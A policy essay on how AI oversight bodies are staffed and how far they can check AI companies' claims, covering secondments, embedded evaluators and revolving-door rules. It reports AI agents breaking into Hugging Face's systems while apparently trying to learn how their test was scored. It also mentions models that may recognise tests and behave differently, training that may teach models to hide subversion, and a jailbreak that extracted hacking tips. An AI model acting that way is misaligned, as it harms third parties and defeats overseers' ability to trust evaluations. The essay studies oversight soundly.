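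Before the 2024 election, Faculty lent an employee to Peter Kyle, who later became the minister in charge of DSIT. The employee worked in his office one day a week for two months, a donation Labour valued at £36,000. After the election, Faculty won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. openDemocracy does not link either contract to the secondments, and both came from departments other than DSIT.

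The government replied that it made "no apologies" for bringing in experts from universities and industry. It said it supported the whole technology sector, not individual companies, and that the usual propriety and ethics rules applied to secondees. But it declined to say what Faculty's employee had worked on, so outsiders cannot check whether the work affected Faculty.

Written answers to MPs haven't always helped either. In March 2025, an MP asked how many people DSIT had borrowed from four named think tanks, and the department truthfully answered that it had borrowed none (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). The question left out the Tony Blair Institute, whose adviser was working in the department at the time.

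None of the three lenders develops the leading models that the AI Security Institute tests. The conflict was more about what the government would buy and promote than about whether a model was safe. Secondees from OpenAI or Anthropic at the institute would be a closer parallel to the utility engineers in Japan's nuclear regulator.

### Fellows, advisers and regulators without records

DSIT also brought in experts from industry through a formal scheme. techUK's *DSIT tech secondees* advertised 25 places on a fellowship in which they would work in government part-time for 12 months. The fellowship's aims included making Britain an "AI powerhouse". Part-time secondees may work for the government and their company in the same week, so any conflict of interest arises immediately rather than when they return to their company full-time.

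Companies can also pay for experts whom they don't employ. DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced that Meta was providing $1 million for a group of AI fellows. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, would place them in government for a year to build open-source tools for transport, public safety and defence. Their work was not oversight, and Meta would not employ them afterwards. A similar grant to a testing institute would be harder to defend if the fellows tested Meta's models.

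Universities can also lend staff. The Institute for Government describes secondments from research into government that usually last between three months and two years. Academics may be less tied to an AI company than its employees are, although some university laboratories depend on company money or computing power.

Advisers are different because they can influence policy without being responsible for testing anything. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, joined Anthropic in 2026. Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the government with concerns about his appointment to a "global lobbying role". openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) complained that a man who was supposed to champion British companies against American ones would now compete with them. Neither complaint is evidence that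 his earlier advice favoured Anthropic, but an adviser who has seen how ministers make decisions is still valuable to a company.

Other regulators might not know how many secondees they take. In 2025 someone asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, how many secondees it had taken from technology and AI companies since July 2024. The ICO replied in *IC-384708-Z6P6* (2025) that it did not hold the information. The reply doesn't show whether the ICO had any secondees, but a regulator without such a count will find it hard to keep them off cases where they have a conflict of interest.

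### The United States

The American institute has had trouble keeping experts. Araujo and colleagues counted about a dozen staff there in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Its first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had run research at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend. The institute was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

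*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the U.S. centre had lost staff, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may want tests that the public will believe, and it may also prefer a voluntary testing body to a regulator that could stop a release. The centre has few people who could tell when a company's own test results are wrong, so it depends on the companies even if it employs nobody from them.

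Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre have also been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money. Neither argument depends on where the staff used to work.

President Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force. In October 2026 Gizmodo reported that he had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton's career was mainly in law and financial regulation, so the Force's ability to judge technical claims will depend more on whom it recruits than on his background.

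The US Tech Force, which the administration announced in December 2025, is closer to secondment. The plan was to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two years, with some experienced managers coming from partner companies, including AI developers. It was mainly meant to help agencies modernise and use AI, so its members would mostly work as builders rather than inspectors. An agency could still come to depend on their advice about which company's system to buy.

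Philanthropists also fund some staff. In 2023 Politico reported on the Horizon fellowship, which used money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to place AI experts in congressional offices and federal agencies. These fellows don't depend on a company for their next promotion. But their funder has its own view of which dangers matter most, and critics pointed to its leaders' personal and financial ties to Anthropic. An oversight body that used philanthropic fellows to avoid depending on companies might end up sharing their funder's assumptions.

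### The European Union and Asia

Unlike the institutes, the European Union's AI Office enforces a law, the AI Act, as well as testing models. As part of the European Commission, it can use the Commission's usual kinds of staff. It has hired technical specialists as contract agents, whose jobs in Commission departments generally last no more than six years. A specialist could therefore stay long enough to become good at the work, but not for a whole career.

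Seconded national experts, whom governments lend to the Commission, are less of a worry than staff lent by companies, though a government whose country has a large AI company may want lighter rules for it.

In 2025 the office also sought outside help with assessing the risks of AI models, inviting bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and sets up a scientific panel that can alert the office to dangers. Panel members and the experts who carry out evaluations must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models.

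This rule clearly excludes a company's current employees. It's less clear whether it excludes a professor who worked at Google DeepMind three years ago, or one whose laboratory uses an AI company's computers. A strict interpretation would protect the panel's independence but exclude many of the people who know most about the newest models. Whoever is on the panel, the office needs staff who can judge the panel's advice and the contractors' work. The International Atomic Energy Agency requires the same of nuclear regulators.

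Japan set up a new AI institute in February 2024. Its first head, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan and had earlier worked at IBM. She had industry experience but had not worked for one of the companies that build the most advanced models. Singapore instead gave the role of AI institute to its existing Digital Trust Centre. This avoids recruiting a whole staff at once, but in 2024 Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre had really become similar to the British and American institutes.

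### How shared backgrounds could blunt scrutiny

One view is that these institutes will go easy on companies because their experts learned the subject at those companies and may want to go back. Research on capture in AI policy provides some support for this, although most of it is about other ways companies gain influence.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on regulatory capture. In 15 of the interviews, experts mentioned companies' ability to set the agenda. In seven, they mentioned cultural capture through status, the mechanism closest to a former employee's respect for old colleagues. These counts show what experts worried about, but don't measure how often each mechanism changes policy.

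Universities may not be an easy alternative source of experts. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work, including an argument that AI companies influence research by controlling data and computing power, funding academics and sponsoring academic events. It also cites Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit the companies. A testing institute without legal powers could contribute to this even if its tests were rigorous, because a government could cite the results as a reason not to regulate.

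Tran and colleagues tested another route to capture, Wagner's theory of information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical information. They examined the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American government consultations about AI. Contrary to what the theory would suggest, businesses cited less evidence than others did in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

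This is good evidence against one simple version of information capture, but it has little to do with staffing. A former employee can pass on a company's assumptions in a meeting without citing anything. Tran and colleagues also counted the sources people gave to officials but did not measure which comments officials believed.

Dickinson worries that capture will lead to too much regulation instead of too little. He says large technology companies help shape complicated rules that smaller rivals struggle to follow. If he is right, a regulator full of former employees of large AI companies might look strict while still serving those companies' interests, and counting its tough decisions would not reveal this.

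A shared background may also affect which dangers staff look for. The British institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people's behaviour. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that institutes like it may neglect bias and fairness. Ministers may have chosen this focus, since Sunak set up the institute after AI company leaders signed a warning about extreme risks. But staff trained at the same few companies may be less likely to question it.

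### The case that these recruits are unusually independent

The opposite view is that someone who gives up most of her income for public work is more likely to want to do it properly. A secondee gives up much less.

Irving is an example of how poorly a CV predicts someone's opinions. He worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in October 2026 he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will destroy humanity at around 50%. That estimate doesn't suggest he is trying to reassure the public on his former employers' behalf. But many people inside AI companies also fear such a disaster, so his opinion doesn't show that he would notice an assumption that everyone there shares.

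Without former company staff, the government would also have learned much less. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that before the institute existed, this kind of safety testing was possible only inside the companies, which had commercial reasons to carry on whatever they found. Some testing would still be possible without former company staff, because the institute also recruits from universities and the intelligence agencies. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

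The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Davies's team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on a new OpenAI chatbot and obtain hacking tips. This counts against the idea that the institute's staff are too friendly with AI companies to test their models thoroughly. But companies welcome many of these findings, because they can fix the problem and release a safer product. A better test of independence would be a finding that a company wanted to suppress, such as one that would delay an important release.

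The institute's voluntary arrangement with the companies makes such a finding awkward. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with them and that this was hard to avoid in a "purely voluntary regime". A lifelong civil servant who needed the companies' permission to test their models would face the same pressure. If the institute's reports turned out to be too lenient, critics might therefore blame the staff's backgrounds for a problem that a law could fix.

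A large pay cut may also select less reliably for commitment as the institute grows. The first people to accept one were probably among the most committed. Later recruits may see two years at the institute as a way to get a better job at an AI company, which could make them work harder or be more careful about offending potential employers.

### Staffing data that could decide between them

Researchers could start to distinguish these two views if institutes recorded where their evaluators worked before and after joining, and what they found while there. The table lists each view's predictions.

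| Evidence | If background and job prospects blunt scrutiny | If the institute attracts independent people |
|---|---|---|
| Faults an evaluator finds in a former employer's models | Fewer or less serious than colleagues find | At least as many, and perhaps more because she knows where to look |
| Reports on a company that later hires the evaluator | Milder than reports on other companies | No milder |
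| Edits between the first draft and the final report | Former employees soften criticism of their old company | No difference by background |
| Evaluators who still hold company shares | More lenient towards that company | No more lenient |

Staff who leave for AI companies may have been stricter than their colleagues, as some SEC lawyers were, so counting departures would not be enough to establish capture.

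Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published information about former officials' next jobs, but only for senior civil servants and special advisers of equivalent rank. An evaluator below those grades could leave for a company whose model she had just tested, and the move would not appear in the published information.

Even complete records might contain too few cases. Suppose evaluators passed 60% of the safeguards made by a future employer but 50% of everyone else's, a gap similar to the one among patent examiners. Researchers would need about 385 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By January 2025 the British institute had tested only 16 models.

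An institute could learn more from a small number of cases by having two teams test the same model separately, with former employees of the developer on only one of them. If that team consistently missed faults that the other found, its members' background would be a likely reason. If it found faults that the other couldn't, the institute would have good evidence for continuing to hire from the companies. Testing every model this way would take twice as many evaluators, but testing a few each year might be feasible.

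## Which claims by AI companies overseers can check for themselves

Overseers depend on AI companies for access to models as well as for recruits. Even an evaluator who has never worked in the industry needs a model to test, and only the company can supply it before release. An oversight body avoids expertise capture if it could detect a wrong claim without the sector's help, and AI overseers can do this for some claims but not others.

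### Two claims about what AI can do

Britain's AI Security Institute has its own tests of hacking ability. In one, according to The New York Times, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could do it much faster. If either company had claimed that its model could not carry out such an attack, the institute could have disproved the claim.

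The institute still needed the companies to give it early access to their models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public, because the company feared the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

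A test like this can more easily disprove than confirm a claim that a model is harmless. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. An overseer who runs the test 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no successes, and needs about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. Extra runs won't help if the model recognises the test and behaves differently, a problem the institute is also studying.

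Anthropic's figures on its own research are much harder to check. In September 2026 the company said its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

An outsider can't test this figure by running Claude, because the figure describes work inside Anthropic. It also depends on how Anthropic counts the work. In an invented example, Claude leads 26 tasks that take two hours each, and people lead 74 that take ten hours each. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but less than 7% of the hours. The figure would also be too high if the models doing the rating overrated their own contribution.

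The table compares what an overseer would need from the company in each case.

| What the overseer needs | To check a model's hacking ability | To check how much research Claude "leads" |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Essential, and only the company can give it before release | Not much use, because the claim is about work inside the company |
| Internal records | Helpful for planning the test | Essential, including the list of tasks, who did them and how the models rated them |
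| Explanation | How to get the model to perform at its best | What counts as leading, and how much weight each task gets |
| Permission to publish | Probably needed for an unreleased model | Needed for nearly all the evidence |

Nobody outside Anthropic has published a matching series for the 26% figure. But METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has checked a related claim about how fast Anthropic's models are improving. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier rate.

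The main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This estimate used Anthropic's own index of test scores, so the researchers relied partly on the company for their method as well as their data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

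Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to its use of data on new models that the company had not yet released. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence. METR had less confidence in its view that nothing would soon slow progress, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

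The public cannot repeat this check. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the redactions removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a list of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against full publication, but a weaker one against showing the evidence to a government body that can keep secrets.

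### Claims about how companies train their models

Britain's AI Security Institute may be less able to check claims about training. The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models, although the institute mentions "privileged access" to companies' development approaches on its website. Both accounts could be right if companies describe their safety methods in general terms but withhold the training data and code.

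Overseers may learn little from a finished model about what its training rewarded. OpenAI has asked Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, to assess whether training gave its models an incentive to subvert safeguards. Someone with only the finished model could test for subversion, but if she found none, she could not tell whether training had removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it.

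Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may come from a company's own use of a model long before release. It also says that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument does not depend on who does the evaluating.

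Outsiders may lack the equipment to repeat an experiment even when a company describes it. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it estimated how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that it asked outsiders to review its methods because few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise to run the experiments.

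OpenAI changed the experiments in response to the reviewers' comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. Competent people can therefore find weaknesses in work they could not reproduce. But they have to trust that the results they receive are accurate and complete, as aviation regulators did with Boeing.

### Risk thresholds and decisions to pause

AI companies publish safety frameworks that explain how they will measure serious risks and what they will do about them. OpenAI, for example, uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California law. Anyone can read a framework and argue that its thresholds are too high, but it is harder to tell whether a company has reached one.

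Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research, which it seems to treat as roughly a doubling of speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in the public version of an August report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97.

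METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read a later assessment by her colleagues, as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

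Better access would not necessarily show whether the company had crossed its threshold of two, because METR's estimate for October had a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3. What a company should do when it can't tell whether it has crossed its own threshold is partly a political question, and a civil servant who knows little about machine learning is entitled to an opinion on it. But she would first need to know how uncertain the company was, which the private report made clearer than the public one.

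An overseer can sometimes reject a company's argument without knowing the right answer. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR 2026). A government statistician could have spotted one of the problems, a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. However, much of Anthropic's other evidence came from internal tests and monitoring and, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, was not public.

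Decisions to pause training raise similar problems. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. An overseer could not verify the pause from the announcement alone and would need records of how the company's chips were being used. To judge whether training should resume, it would need test results for the new safeguards and people who could tell whether the tests had been difficult enough.

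### Computing power, spending and staff

Computing power is the part of an AI company's budget that matters most for predicting what its models will soon be able to do. METR saw Anthropic's data on training compute and staff, which made its researchers confident that the faster progress did not come from faster growth in training compute. Companies rarely offer this kind of access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information.

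According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. An ordinary auditor with access to their accounts could confirm that each had spent $200 million a year on projects labelled as safety.

The auditor would have more trouble deciding whether the label was right, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. If three-quarters of the money went to such work, $50 million a year would be left for safety research with no obvious commercial use. Counting safety staff has the same problem, because an engineer may improve a product and test its safeguards on the same day.

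Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which would require it to publish audited accounts. These would show its total spending, but probably not the share of its computing power that went to safety research. An overseer that wanted this figure would have to ask for internal records, and would need a technical expert to decide which work counts as safety research.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face incident

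In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two staff from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, to investigate. The three reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

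Hugging Face could see from its own systems that someone had broken in, but evidence of why the agents did it was in OpenAI's records. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes how the investigators got those records. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days at the company, but they eventually made three visits totalling six days. They were skilled enough to notice gaps in the data, but they needed OpenAI to supply what was missing, and a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit.

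The investigators also had too little time to read the more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Three people reading for eight hours a day on all six days would each have had to read about eight every minute. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, who complained that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

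Using AI to check a company's claims could make overseers dependent on the sector in another way. If they can read the company's records only with the help of AI, and the best AI comes from that company or its rivals, they rely on the sector for tools as well as data. If the model they use shares a blind spot with the model under investigation, the two would tend to make the same errors.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they admitted that when deciding what to write and redact, they had considered whether they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

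That admission is the best evidence that an overseer can depend on a company without needing its money or a job there. The investigators had a good motive, since a company that regrets inviting them might not invite anyone next time. An inspector with a legal right of entry would worry less about this.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies on a more lasting basis. An embedded evaluator works at the company with continuing access to its models and staff. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access".

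An overseer can place an evaluator inside a company, which is the reverse of the company seconding staff to the overseer. Her employer is outside the company, so she does not need the company for promotion. But the company decides which systems she can log into and which employees she can talk to, and she may come to see its problems as its staff do.

By the end of November 2026 both companies had begun putting the idea into practice. In October Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. METR's report on faster progress came from an earlier, separate project. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors.

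| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | "Employee-like", according to Anthropic | METR will publish the results of its risk assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected internal tests and safety documents, for six weeks from early December | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and approved employees, for four months | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
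| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The companies choose the evaluators. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible, because a careless or dishonest evaluator could leak valuable secrets to a rival. But a company could also use screening to keep out a persistent critic.

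Payment arrangements vary. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but has discussed trials in which nonprofits would use their own money. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies have given it free access to their models. Transluce is also working unpaid, but OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing equipment and a workspace.

Accenture's position is the most awkward, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators wrote that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire has no such partnership with OpenAI, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire rejected OpenAI's offer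 to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire feels little pressure to please OpenAI.

A company may be able to drop an evaluator without a formal power to dismiss it. Transluce's published terms do not cover dismissal, but its pilot with OpenAI lasts only six weeks, and the details of a follow-up planned for 2027 have not been settled. OpenAI could drop an evaluator it found troublesome by not agreeing to those details. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. Outsiders cannot tell how the committee would handle a complaint against the company.

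The rules on publication have improved. Contracts that OpenAI quoted in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing research about unreleased models. Apollo can now explain in public how redactions limited its conclusions, and Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused. Reuters found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, according to people familiar with the talks, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed within days. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports from new ones.

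Access to employees remains a weak point. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots and complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

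OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it will be able to read a model's raw chain of thought, the text the model produces as it works through a problem. This text could reveal deception that doesn't show in the model's final answer.

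Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to tell evaluators about problems.

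Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims the developer has made. Readers could then see which claims held up under testing and which the evaluators couldn't test. This should make reports harder to fudge, but the developer could leave its most doubtful claims off the list, so evaluators would need the right to add claims themselves.

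Working inside only one company can also make it harder for evaluators to compare companies. Measures under discussion in October included a ban on evaluators working at two companies at once. The ban would help protect secrets, but evaluators learn from seeing how different companies handle the same danger. Before the new scheme, METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for one report, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises.

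### Powers to demand evidence

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any AI overseer so far. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company, test a model, require access to the model's source code and impose fines. A company cannot lawfully refuse access because it dislikes the evaluator or the last report.

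The Commission still needs people who can use what it obtains. A request for training records could produce far more material than its AI Office can read, even with outside help. METR's investigators had this problem with the records of a single incident. The office will also need someone who can tell when records are missing.

American states rely more on auditors. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has provided for a register of AI auditors. Under such laws a state still needs a few experts who can tell a thorough audit from a poor one, though it does not need enough to test every model. A register, for example, can keep out incompetent auditors only if the officials who run it can recognise them. The pool of auditors is also small, so the auditors may be organisations that already depend on AI companies for access.

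California can also obtain evidence through a lawsuit. It sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The state's lawyers can seek internal documents and question employees under oath, which an embedded evaluator cannot do. They will probably need expert witnesses to interpret the evidence, and the process can take years, by which time the company will have replaced the models in question.

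The White House accord of September 2026 gives the government no comparable power. Signatories agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but Reuters notes that the one-page text does not specify how the reviews should work. The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors. But it is voluntary, and the federal centre that could have judged the assessors' work has few staff left.

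## Safeguards and what each one costs

Most safeguards address only one of the ways borrowed staff can weaken an oversight body. Suppose a nuclear regulator borrows an engineer from Utility A for two years. She might go easy on Utility A, or miss an error in safety software that every utility uses. When she returns to the utility, the regulator might have nobody left who can do her work. The table gives a rough judgement of how much various safeguards would help with each problem.

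| Safeguard | Leniency towards Utility A | Error in the shared software | Loss of her skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| She declares her employer publicly | A little | None | None |
| She does no work on Utility A | A lot | None | None |
| She must wait a year before returning to the industry | Some | None | None, and it may deter her successor |
| A career reviewer repeats her main calculations and signs the review | A lot | Only with different software | A lot |
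| A university engineer gives a second opinion | Some | A lot, if he uses other methods | A little |
| The regulator limits secondees to a fifth of its staff | A little | A little | Some |

Keeping the engineer away from Utility A's applications does not address the second problem, shared assumptions. In the earlier example of correlated errors, 13.6% of faults got past both a company and a reviewer who shared its assumptions. If engineers at every utility share those assumptions, 13.6% of faults will still get past both the company and the engineer when she reviews Utility B.

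### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure imposes almost no burden, but many British regulators lacked even that safeguard when the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official advisory body, examined them in 2016. Its report, *Striking the Balance*, drew on 26 interviews and a survey of more than 70 regulators. The committee later wrote on its blog that under a third of the 63 bodies it had surveyed at the time had a policy on staff moving into the sector they regulated. Even fewer had one on hiring from it.

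The Committee on Standards in Public Life thought that banning such moves was "both unachievable and also undesirable" because regulators and companies need to work together. It recommended that regulators at least follow the rules for civil servants, which do not automatically bind them. It noted that secondments were becoming more common. A policy that covers only people who resign would miss secondees, so a regulator's code of conduct needs to mention them explicitly. The problem was mostly a lack of rules. In a follow-up, *Striking the balance* (2017), the committee said the research had broadly reassured it that regulators were committed to high standards.

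Without disclosure, outsiders have to reconstruct people's careers themselves. Kersley, in *An unregulated merry-go-round*, used five years of annual reports from 13 large British regulators to trace 146 board members and senior executives who had left for new posts. Of these, 63 had gone to sectors their regulator oversaw. Kersley could not trace another 22 people, and found no evidence that anyone named in the article had acted improperly. Not all the moves counted were into industry, since some people left the health regulator for the National Health Service.

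Recusal, in which someone takes no part in a decision that affects their own interests, has greater drawbacks when an industry has few companies. Suppose an AI institute borrows four people from each of three companies. Whenever it tests one company's model, four of its 12 secondees must step aside, and the other eight work for rivals that might gain from a harsh report or from seeing the tested company's secrets. In an industry with 30 companies, recusal would remove fewer people, and those remaining would be less likely to work for a direct competitor.

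### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars a person, for a fixed time, from working for a former or future employer or from deciding matters that affect it. In Britain, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) used to advise on jobs ministers and senior officials wanted to take after leaving government. Its advice was not binding, and its chair, Lord Pickles, agreed with critics who called the system toothless.

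The government closed ACOBA on 13 October 2025. Ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards and officials to the Civil Service Commission, according to the government notice *ACOBA's closure* (2025). The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025) apply to senior civil servants for two years after they leave. But the commission deals only with senior people. Departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves, according to Stuart's *Advising on exits* (2025). Most technical staff at the AI Security Institute would therefore presumably apply to their own department.

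The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* explains that American law mainly restricts whom former officials may contact rather than which jobs they may take. A senior official can therefore join a company she used to regulate and advise it privately, as long as she waits a year before lobbying her old agency.

The best evidence on how such rules affect people still in government comes from *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), which uses payroll records of 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021. The one-year restriction applies only to people whose basic salary reaches a threshold, recently about $185,000. Employees who want to be free to take an industry job therefore have a reason to keep their salary just below the threshold.

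In 35 agencies, an unusually large number of employees earned just under the salary threshold for the restriction. An estimated 31% of the relevant staff in those agencies were avoiding it, giving up about $11,000 in salary to do so. The SEC provided a useful check because the restriction did not cover its staff until 2013, and they clustered below the threshold only after that.

These employees had earned more promotions and bigger bonuses than their colleagues earlier in their careers, but accepted fewer promotions as they approached the threshold. The rule therefore led some of the agencies' best people to avoid senior posts, a drawback that would not show up in a count of recruits.

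It is harder to tell whether the prospect of industry jobs made these agencies lenient. The 35 agencies had 51% fewer paperwork regulations than comparable agencies, after controlling for size, pay and powers. But Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledge that agencies were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Fewer regulations may also reflect good judgement, and the researchers take no position on whether the public was better or worse off.

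They then used a model to estimate what other policies would do.

| Change in policy | Change in leniency | Change in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year restriction | +1.3% | +0.11% |
| Extend it to two years | −0.11% | Slightly negative |
| Double the expected cost of being lenient, through closer monitoring | −50.3% | −3.0% |

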